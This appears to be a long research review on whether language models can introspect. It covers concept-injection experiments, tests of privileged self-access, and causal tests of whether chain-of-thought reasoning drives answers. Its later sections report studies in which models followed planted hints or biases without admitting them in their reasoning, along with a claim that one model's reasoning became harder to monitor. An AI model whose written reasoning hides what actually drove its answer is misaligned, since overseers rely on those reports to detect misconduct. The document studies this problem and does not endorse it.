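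Models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but they had no extra advantage in predicting themselves once the researchers allowed for similarity. They did well on the grammar task whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities, yet the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, had the same result, even for strings of random words with no correct answer.

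Binder's models were fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour, but Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning and did not repeat Binder's experiment. They also accept that larger, closed models might behave differently. Their results show that comparing dissimilar models cannot establish privileged access, but leave open whether Binder's models had it.

The prompt can create the same illusion. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted texts into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new texts. Its success seemed to show that it could monitor its activations, but the text was a common cause of the activations and the answers. Singh and colleagues found that when the groups came from the main direction of variation in the activations, a simple classifier with access only to the input words did about as well as the model. When the groups came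 from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the texts, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues add that privileged access would not be enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model that labels a film review as positive also relies on its internal states, but we would not normally say it is reporting on them. For that, they require a representation that is *about* another internal state, which is a stricter condition than grounding.

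### Training reports to match behaviour

Researchers can train models to describe themselves more reliably. Plunkett and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models again, using the correct weights for half of the buyers as examples of good reports, and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. This second round of training can't have stored the answers for the buyers in the test, because it did not include them. It may have taught the models to draw on what they had already stored, or merely to use the scale more consistently.

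Training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had instilled, such as which cereal they thought Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, would choose. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. But common sense could again explain these correlations, because a model's general idea of Valjean can shape both the choices it makes for him and the weights it reports. This experiment lacked the random weights that ruled out that explanation in the first one.

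In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026), a researcher at MIT, proposes tying a model's self-descriptions to its behaviour in both directions. If a medical model tends to change its diagnosis to suit the user's suggestions, training should make it say so. Conversely, if training makes the model say that it ignores such suggestions, it should start to ignore them. Li hopes that the second kind of training would also make models more predictable by pushing them towards behaviour that they can describe.

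Li and colleagues trained models to describe the results of experiments on their own internal computations. They report that the models did this better than other models trained to explain them, especially when there were few examples to learn from. Atkinson and colleagues describe this result as a model needing less data to learn to explain itself. This is evidence of privileged access to the facts tested, though Song and colleagues' question about similarity applies here too.

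Training a model to describe itself may change the behaviour it is learning to describe. A description that was correct at the start can then become false, so researchers may have to keep measuring the behaviour and rewriting the training examples. Many descriptions are also easy to guess from the prompt. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone would expect "Paris" and "capital" to affect the model's next word more than "the" does, so a model could correctly say which words mattered without introspection.

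Training for agreement also leaves the causal arrangement open, because it rewards any match between description and behaviour. Li therefore adds the requirement that changing one should change the other. For instance, if researchers make the medical model less deferential, its description should change without further instruction.

If researchers fine-tune the model to be less deferential, the new examples may change its self-description directly, which would be causal bypassing again. The training might also damage the process that produced the earlier descriptions, so a failure to update would not show that those descriptions were ungrounded. Changing an activation during a single run rules out new training as a shared cause because the weights stay the same, but the changed activation may still affect the report through a separate route.

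## Reports of states placed inside a model

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested models' reports by changing their activations during a single run. He first published these experiments in October 2025. His method, concept injection, is a form of steering in which the researcher also asks the model whether it notices anything.

To find a direction for "bread", he gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies. He then subtracts its average activations for other words:

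```
direction for bread   =  activations for "bread"  −  average activations for other words
altered activations   =  normal activations  +  strength × direction for bread
```

In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on half the trials. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, he adds the direction from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, he uses exactly the same prompt but adds nothing.

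In one example, he injected a direction representing text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It said this before the injection had visibly affected anything it wrote, so it could not have been working backwards from its own words, as the anxious woman does from her ticket.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming it, and then named it correctly. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Over 100 control trials, none of the standard models claimed to detect anything. Abstract nouns such as "justice" worked best. Random directions worked less well even when he made them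 larger, so the models were not reacting only to the size of the disturbance.

Besides accuracy, grounding and internality, Lindsey has a fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, which requires the model to register that it is in a state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", a natural opening, and the next word is "love". The report is accurate and would change if the state changed, but the model may not have recognised the state until the word appeared. Lindsey does not claim to have found a metacognitive representation directly. His yes-or-no question tests for one indirectly, because an impulse to write "bread" does not by itself answer the question.

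### Noticing an injection and naming it

The two halves of the model's answer may have different causes:

```
Naming:     injection → "bread" becomes a more probable word → "It's about bread"
Noticing:   injection → ? → "Yes, I detect an injected thought"
```

Steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread whatever the question, so naming the injected concept is open to causal bypassing. Noticing the injection seems harder to explain that way. A direction for bread has no connection with the idea of an injection, so it is hard to see how it could lead to a claim about injections except through the altered state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett made this argument in 2025, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes noticing as the best existing test against bypassing.

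That argument works only if nobody can think of another route, and a critic soon suggested one. A playwright might stand to win a bet if she can work the word "bread" naturally into her play. She is writing a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. She has the patient say yes so that he can then describe a smell of bread, and what he really feels doesn't affect her choice. An injection might similarly incline a model to steer the conversation to bread, and "yes" might be the easiest way to begin. The "yes" would come before the word "bread" and would depend on the injection, even if nothing in the model had registered an injection.

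Lindsey then tried a prompt that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it did not detect a thought, which let it mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still detected injections on nine of 50 trials (18%). This weakens the objection, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%, so the new prompt could have removed a good part of the effect without the results showing it.

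Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, tested more prompts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B. One prompt rewarded the model for detecting an injection but penalised it for mentioning any concept. The model still detected injections at a moderate rate and made no false claims, so it does not seem to say "yes" merely as a pretext for naming the concept. When asked to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, Gemma claimed injections that had not happened. Gemma can evidently write like the playwright, but it made no such false claims in the standard version of the experiment.

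### Detecting something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen made 4,733 such mistakes, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". A model that could partly identify the concept would probably guess related words, such as "cake" for "bread", but the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts.

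The researchers also made two changes that affected naming of the concept more than detection of the injection. In the first, they wrote the model's reply to the instructions for it, as a single word such as "Bread", and then injected the same concept. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and detection by at most 11. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. Correct guesses also came later in its replies than wrong ones. With injections in one layer, the right word first appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses.

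A model that reports detecting a thought about bread is therefore claiming both that something is odd and that the odd thing is a thought about bread. The first claim may rest on a real signal even if the model invented the second. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. The signal still depends in some way on the concept injected. In Macar and colleagues' tests, Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments".

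Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence that some information about an injected concept does reach the model's answer. They injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and switched the injection off before the model answered, so the injection could affect the answer only through stored intermediate results. By default the model almost always denied noticing anything, but it detected far more injections when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

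With that document, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the stored results may make the right word more probable without the model recognising anything.

| Study and model | Injections detected | False claims on control trials |
|---|---|---|
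| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, counting only those also named correctly | 0 of 100 |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma3-27B | 39% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen 32B | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.6 percentage points higher with the document |

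Lederman and Mahowald's percentages exclude incoherent replies, which strong injections often produce. In all these studies, a model's claim to detect an injection is much better evidence that one occurred than a denial is that none did. With Gemma's rates, someone who initially thought an injection was 50% likely should still think it about 38% likely after the model denies noticing one.

### Loss of confidence as a rival explanation

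A disturbance to a model's activations might make it less sure of all its answers, including its usual "no". Lindsey found that the same injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". But Agastya Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that counting answers is too crude a check.

A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and the gap between two words' scores determines their relative probability. Suppose an injection raises the score of "yes" by 4 points relative to "no". If "yes" was 10 points below "no", as it might be for "Is the Earth flat?", its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which hardly anyone would notice. If it was 2 points below, as it might be for a question about injected thoughts, the same shift raises its probability from 12% to 88%.

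Sridharan therefore measured the gaps directly in 14 open models. On average, injections moved answers to the detection question about as far towards "yes" as answers to the factual questions (a difference of 0.013 points, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16). But the effects in some models were large, ranging from +4.14 in the smallest Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one.

He also reversed the questions. A general push towards "yes" would make a model more confident that the Earth is round, but several models became less confident, which would be expected if injections move every answer towards even odds. The reversed detection question, which asked whether the trial was a control trial, gave erratic results. One model became more likely to answer that nobody had injected anything.

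Loss of confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would raise the rate of "yes" answers only as far as 50%, and Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees". But it may account for some of the positive answers. At one layer and strength, Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen answered "yes" on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At the layers where it did distinguish the two, it detected injections more often than it wrongly answered "yes" to any of these control questions.

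In another test, Sridharan injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept, then asked the models about a thought of oceans. No model shifted significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept was "oceans" than when it was unrelated. He concludes that the models meet neither Lindsey's internality criterion nor Lindsey's fourth criterion. This conclusion seems too strong. The result is evidence that the models did not recognise the concept, but Lindsey explicitly allows that a model might represent only one property of a thought, such as that it is unusual in the context. A commenter from Pearson-Vogel's group also objected that Sridharan left the injection on while the models answered, which adds noise that the group's own method avoids.

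### The components behind the report

If the injection leads to the claim through a process inside the network, researchers should be able to find that process and interrupt it. Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma3-27B, which they call gates, that push the model towards "no" by default. The gates are most active when there is no injection. An injection in layer 37 activates a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, in the following layers. These suppress the gates, most of which are in layers 45 to 61, and the model can then answer "yes".

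```
injection → evidence carriers → gates suppressed → "yes"
injection → largely separate later processes → "bread"
```

To test this account, they reset the gates to the values they take without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The reset had a smaller effect on naming. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept on 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7% before the reset. They also suppressed the evidence carriers, which roughly doubled the main gate's activity.

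The researchers also copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection. The model then claimed to detect an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. This supports their account of the route but also shows that the claim depends more directly on the gates than on the injection. The claim will be accurate only as long as injections, and nothing else, suppress the gates.

The researchers tested whether the model detects some concepts easily only because they lie along a direction that means "yes". For pairs of such concepts, they injected the difference between the two concepts' directions and then its opposite. A single "yes" direction could explain detection in at most one of the two cases, but the model detected both for 23.3% of pairs.

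The ability to tell injections from controls appears only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, false reports fell to about zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training may also lead a model to answer "no" even when the signal is present. Removing a direction responsible for refusals in Gemma raised detection at a low injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

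*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a bias towards "yes" would not help. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of these positions or nowhere, and the model has to name the position or answer "none". They score its answer before it has written anything, so it cannot use its own reply as a clue and nobody has to interpret the reply.

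Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position out of ten on 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing would give 10%. The models also claimed an injection on 11% to 37% of control trials, far more often than Lindsey's models did. The test used only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so success rates would probably be lower for concepts in general.

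Zou and colleagues looked for the cause in attention heads, the components that move information between positions. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any position. The researchers call these gate heads, but they are different components from Macar and colleagues' gates. One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, affect which position the model reports. The researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, into a run without an injection. The models reported the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on only 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried a position.

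### Anything unusual, or an injection in particular

In Lindsey's experiment, an injection is the only unusual thing that can happen, so a model that specifically detected injections would give the same answers as one that detected anything unusual. Singh and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by adding what they call a gaslight condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody alters its activations directly.

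Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary injection and control trials, but also frequently reported injected thoughts in the gaslight condition. When the researchers added a third answer option for manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

```
injection        →  unusual state  →  "I detect an injected thought"
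strange prompt   →  unusual state  →  "I detect an injected thought"
```

If this diagram is right, the report is based on an unusual state but is poor evidence that anyone injected anything. Similarly, a woman whose heart is racing may be right that something is wrong but mistaken that someone drugged her coffee.

Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues have a stricter requirement, that one state represent another, and argue that reports alone cannot establish this. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might be very accurate, but it would not be monitoring its states in their sense. The weaker standard is enough for asking whether S causes R. The stricter one matters if we want to conclude that the model knows what state it is in. A model that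 fails the gaslight test may still have this knowledge, since, as Singh and colleagues accept, a system could monitor what its states contain without knowing where they came from.

### Keeping the question and changing the examples

Whereas concept injection varies the state and keeps the prompt the same, *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop submission, varies the prompt and keeps the named state the same. The researchers steered three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded their answers to 20 questions. They then asked the unsteered models how they would answer if steered towards one of these emotions, such as joy. Some prompts included four sample answers from a model steered towards another emotion, such as anger.

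The researchers measured how many words each report shared with the real anger answers and subtracted the number it shared with the real joy answers. A positive score means the report was closer to anger, the wrong emotion.

| Model | No examples | Examples of the wrong emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.025 | +0.030 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.022 | +0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 | +0.114 |

The examples pulled all three models slightly towards the wrong emotion. By comparison, answers from a model actually steered towards the right emotion score between −0.75 and −0.96. In a separate version, the models first had to identify which emotion the examples came from. The pull was close to zero when the identification was correct. When it was false, Gemma and Llama again leaned towards the wrong emotion, but Qwen did not.

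The models in this study were predicting states they were not in, so their answers are little evidence about whether a model can report a state it is in. But the method would also be useful for reports of present states, because a report that changes with the prompt while the state stays the same must depend partly on something other than the state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' document may be an example. It greatly increased detection of the same injections, either by making the model more willing to report a signal or by changing how the network processed it.

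### States that arise without an injection

Models never encounter injected concepts in training, so detecting them might reveal little about more ordinary reports. Lindsey also studied whether a model can tell if it meant to say something. He showed it a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

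Injecting the direction for "bread" into the activations before the reply made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intentional, and the model sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the direction after the reply, during the question about intention, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on what the network computed before the word appeared.

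Lindsey changed only the earlier state, whereas the choice-blindness experiment changed only the apparent choice. Although one experiment studied a language model and the other studied people, together they show that an account of an intention can draw on either the earlier state or the apparent choice. Neither guarantees that the account is true, since the model said it had intended a word that Lindsey had written.

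This experiment may also involve bypassing. The injection could have made bread seem like part of the conversation, so the word no longer looked out of place, without creating anything like an intention to say it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, which makes it less likely that the injection had overwritten the text. The injection had its largest effect slightly more than halfway through the network, and the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, did not work here. A model that can make one of these reports reliably may therefore be unable to make the other.

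Instructions can produce states without any injection. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. Their activations represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to think about aquariums, although some trace remained in that case too. Since these states arise through the network's normal processing, they avoid the worry about unnatural activations. But the instruction that produces the state also names it, so a model could report the state without consulting it:

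```
U (instruction)  →  S (representation of aquariums)
U (instruction)  →  R ("I'm thinking about aquariums")
```

The same problem would affect a test of a model's reports about its emotional states. A conversation that produces a state resembling distress also contains cues about how someone in that conversation would answer. Even a close match between the model's ratings of its distress and a probe's readings could arise because the conversation influenced both, without the state influencing the ratings.

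## Written reasoning and the answer that follows it

Language models also describe their own thinking when nobody has asked about their internal states. They do this in a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 625,126 and 542,611. The model writes that it will go digit by digit, that 6 and 1 make 7, and so on, and ends with 1,167,737.

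The written reasoning reads like a report (R) of how the model reached its answer (A). But it comes before the answer, and the model processes it while producing the answer, so the report may be a cause of the answer it explains. It may also have no effect on the answer, since, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reasoning can come before an answer without causing it.

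Let U be the prompt and S a leaning towards one answer that forms before the model starts writing. There are four possibilities:

```
The text produces the answer:     U → R → A
The prompt produces both:         U → R        and    U → A
An answer settled early:          U → S → R    and    S → A
A mixture:                        U → R → A    and    U → A
```

If the written reasoning produces the answer, a model adding two numbers needs the carries it wrote down to get the sum right. If the prompt produces both the reasoning and the answer, the model gets the sum directly from the question and separately writes the kind of working that usually goes with one. If the answer is settled early, a model given a multiple-choice question is already likely to answer (B) before it starts writing, and it then writes an argument for (B), much as people justify choices they have already made.

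The written reasoning has no effect on the answer when the prompt produces the two separately, or when the answer is settled early. Editing the text cannot distinguish these cases, because the answer stays the same in both. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the internal state S, with all the difficulties of altering activations.

### Changing the instruction and the text separately

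Text is much easier to change than an activation, because a researcher can read it and choose exactly which words to replace. Bao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on six tasks in arithmetic and logic.

To test whether the text affects the answer, they kept the instruction the same and scrambled the reasoning, by putting in random digits or negating the last third of the statements. For some tasks, they also supplied a correct worked solution. To test whether the instruction affects the answer directly, they kept the reasoning the same and either reworded the instruction or added a remark recommending a wrong answer. The question itself never changed. These are some of GPT-3.5's scores:

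| Task | Its own reasoning | Scrambled reasoning | Correct reasoning supplied | Its own reasoning, plus a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 74.2% | 1.8% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 0% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 22.8% |

On word problems, the model's answers depended on its written reasoning and not on the suggestion, which fits a causal chain from reasoning to answer. On addition, the reverse was true. More than 60% of the model's incorrect reasoning on addition was followed by a correct answer, and for GPT-4 the figure was 74%.

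Across all 24 pairs of model and task, Bao and colleagues found four chains, five cases in which only the instruction affected the answer, ten in which both the instruction and the text did, and five in which neither did. The text therefore had no detectable effect on the answer in ten of the 24 pairs. Bao and colleagues call the five cases with neither effect "isolation", but something must have determined those answers. The obvious candidate is the question, which also led the model to write the text. If U is the question, most of these five cases are probably forks too.

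These labels don't show how large an effect is, because the researchers drew an arrow wherever it was statistically significant. Scrambling the reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's score by four percentage points on a set of logic questions and by 72 points on the word problems, yet both count as cases of the text causing the answer.

### The same tests on reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, often by rewarding answers that a program can check. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) applied similar tests to five reasoning models and five ordinary ones. They found a causal chain in 63% of the pairs for reasoning models and 30% for ordinary models. The written reasoning had a significant effect on the answer in 93% of the pairs for reasoning models and 53% for ordinary models.

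DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were both trained with checkable rewards, showed a chain on five of six tasks. Three smaller models, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, showed one on three of six. Finished models differ in many ways besides their training method, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the rewards caused the difference. However, Fu and colleagues also tracked models during training with such rewards and report that the causal structure improved as training progressed.

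DeepSeek-R1 writes two texts before its answer, a long exploration and then a tidier solution. When researchers scrambled the solution, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. When they scrambled the exploration but kept the solution, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on any task. This second test measured only the exploration's direct effect on the answer. The exploration may also have affected the answer by shaping the solution, which the researchers held fixed, so the test cannot establish that the exploration is only for show. To measure its total effect, they would have to change the exploration and let the model write a new solution.

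The findings also depend on details of the test. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4's answers to school word problems depended on its reasoning. In the 2025 paper, scrambling the reasoning for problems from the same collection only lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 94.6% to 93.2%, and Fu and colleagues recorded no effect. A causal chain found in one study therefore applies to a particular model, task and way of editing the reasoning, and may not hold when one of them changes.

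### What cutting or editing the text can show

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue the reasoning from there, and then asked for an answer. The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

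| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 44% | 52% | 28% / 43% |
| Logic, from a civil service exam | 26% | 31% | 42% / 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 12% | 23% | 71% / 66% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% / 96% |

The logic questions show that text can affect answers without improving them. The reasoning changed many answers, but corrected hardly more than it spoiled.

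The researchers also considered whether a model might benefit from the text without using its meaning. Extra text gives a model more computation before it answers, but rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy. The model might have encoded useful information in its choice of words, but accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning.

If an answer changes when a researcher changes only the written reasoning, the reasoning affects the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. On the easy science questions, the model may not have used its reasoning, or it may have used it but been able to answer from the question alone when the reasoning was missing. The second case would be preemption again, with the question as the backup cause. Inserting a mistake is a better test, because the mistake should change the answer if the model relies on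 the text. But the model may correct the mistake in a later sentence and give the original answer while still relying on what it wrote.

An edit can also make the reasoning look more important than it is. Lanham and colleagues note that the last steps almost always state the answer. A model could settle on (B), write several sentences of argument, write "so the answer is (B)", and then copy the letter. Changing that last sentence would change the answer, even though the argument above it had no effect. One way to investigate this is to treat each step as a separate variable. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) does this and proposes a measure of the causal effect of one step on another.

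### Difficulty and the need to write things down

In Lanham and colleagues' tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of eight question sets. On addition problems, whose difficulty the researchers could control, the reasoning affected answers less in larger models and more on harder problems. The researchers suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can confidently predict the answer without it.

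This would mean that the same model's written reasoning could have no effect on its answer to an easy question but be essential to answering a hard one. Results for a 2023 model on school science are therefore weak evidence of whether a newer model depends on its written reasoning for a research problem. The newer model needs written reasoning for fewer of the old questions, but people give it harder ones.

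*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) repeats Lanham and colleagues' tests in several languages, and argues that answers depend more on written reasoning in languages where models have less text to learn from. However, some of its estimates differ in direction between the tests.

DeepSeek-R1's results complicate the explanation because the effect of scrambling its solutions did not simply rise with difficulty. Scrambling reduced accuracy far more on addition than on competition mathematics, where it fell from 96.2% to 85.8%. A model may have learned to follow its text even on tasks it could do without that text. Scrambled digits may also be easier to recognise as wrong in a mathematical argument than in a column of figures.

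### Planting a hint

Researchers edit the written reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. To test whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, they introduce an influence themselves so that they know what to look for.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions that pushed them towards a particular answer, for instance by making (A) the correct option every time. The models' answers followed the pattern, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the pattern.

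Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions.

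So difficulty appears to help on one test and hurt on the other. There is no contradiction, because a model can depend heavily on its text and still leave the hint out of it. Suppose that a model chooses (B) at the following rates, depending on whether the prompt contains a hint towards (B) and whether the model wrote its reasoning with the hint in view:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
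|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 20% | 65% |
| Prompt with the hint | 25% | 70% |

The hint raises the rate from 20% to 70%. Most of that effect passes through the reasoning, because pasting the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint is enough to raise the rate to 65%. This could happen even if the reasoning never mentions a professor. The hint may simply have led the model to look for arguments in favour of (B), and those arguments then persuaded it:

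```
hint → arguments for (B) → "(B)"
```

If a hint changed the answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is an incomplete account of what produced the answer, though it may still have influenced the answer.

The same table shows why an edit that changes the answer does not prove the account is complete. Replacing the hinted reasoning would sharply lower the rate, so the text passes the editing test, but it omits why the model argued for (B). Bao and colleagues' test for a chain has the same limitation. It keeps the original reasoning and adds the suggestion afterwards, which corresponds to comparing 20% with 25%. A model like this one might well count as a chain, which they associate with faithful reasoning, even though its reasoning omits the main influence on its answer.

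Both tests leave out an important feature of ordinary use, which is that nobody knows the influences in advance. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses Turpin and colleagues' version of 2,592 questions about two people or groups who differ in one respect, such as age or religion. The text never states the answer, so a model has no proper basis for picking either one. Earlier work found that models rely on social biases in these cases without acknowledging them in their explanations. Because the bias was already in the model, it is a more realistic influence than a planted hint, but it is also harder to isolate.

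Omissions from a model's reasoning matter to anyone who reads it to check for misconduct. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning that reading it is a less dependable way to find out what the model is doing.

### Explanations written after the answer

An explanation that comes after an answer cannot have produced it, so we cannot learn where the answer came from by editing the explanation. The explanation may instead be inferred from the answer, just as the woman inferred from her train ticket that she must have been anxious. A simple case led to a dispute about whether such an inference can count as introspection.

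Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The temperature, T, determines how the scores of the possible next words become probabilities:

```
probability of a word  =  exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all words
```

If one word scores 2 points more than another, it is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5. High temperatures therefore produce stranger text. The setting applies after the network computes its scores, so the network does not receive it as an input.

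In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low", because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes and "quivering scents", and answered "high".

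They count this as a minimal case of introspection. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The model could not have learned the answer in training, because the user sets the temperature for each conversation. The causal route is also clear:

```
temperature → style of the sentence → "HIGH" or "LOW"
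```

Comșa and Shanahan contrast this with a case in which a Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. They do not count the description as introspection because it most likely came from human writing about poetry, with no relevant connection to what happened inside the model. Their definition is useful here because it excludes fluent reports that have the wrong cause.

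Critics object that the route runs through text anyone could read. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is true and his fever helped to cause it, but he has not introspected. They propose that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a model must be more reliable about its own states than an outsider could be without using more computation than the model. Song's study of grammar judgements also looked for this kind of access.

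Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares the model to someone who rereads a paragraph she has written, finds it confused, and concludes that she must have been anxious. That person could judge a stranger's paragraph the same way. Zakharova argues that introspection leaves no room for a mistake about whose state it is. A person who feels hungry does not have to ask whether the hunger is hers, but when a model detects a high temperature in a text, it is still reasonable to ask whether the model wrote that text.

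Comșa and Shanahan can reply that many philosophers and psychologists think people also know themselves partly by inference, using the same theory of mind they apply to others. They add that a model could make the whole inference in a hidden monologue, so that the user would see only the conclusion. Song and colleagues answer that hiding the text would not help, because an outsider could still ask the model for a sentence and judge it. The dispute over what "introspection" means may have no winner, but Song and colleagues have the better case on practical value, since a self-report that an outside observer could match gives us no information we could not get without it.

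Song and colleagues also tested how well the method works. They asked four newer models to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or one with no adjective specified, about elephants, unicorns or the fictional creatures called murlocs, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The prompt was therefore a second cause of the style, and it largely drowned out the first:

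```
temperature           → style → "HIGH" or "LOW"
request for "crazy"   → style → "HIGH" or "LOW"
```

Song and colleagues then compared a model's judgement of its own temperature with other models' judgements of the same sentences, a comparison Zakharova also recommends. Self-reports were no more accurate than the other models' guesses, and neither did better than chance. Comșa and Shanahan had offered their examples to clarify a concept and did not claim that the method was reliable. The Gemini models they used were also no longer available for Song and colleagues to test. But the newer results suggest that the causal link meant to make these reports introspective is weak in practice.

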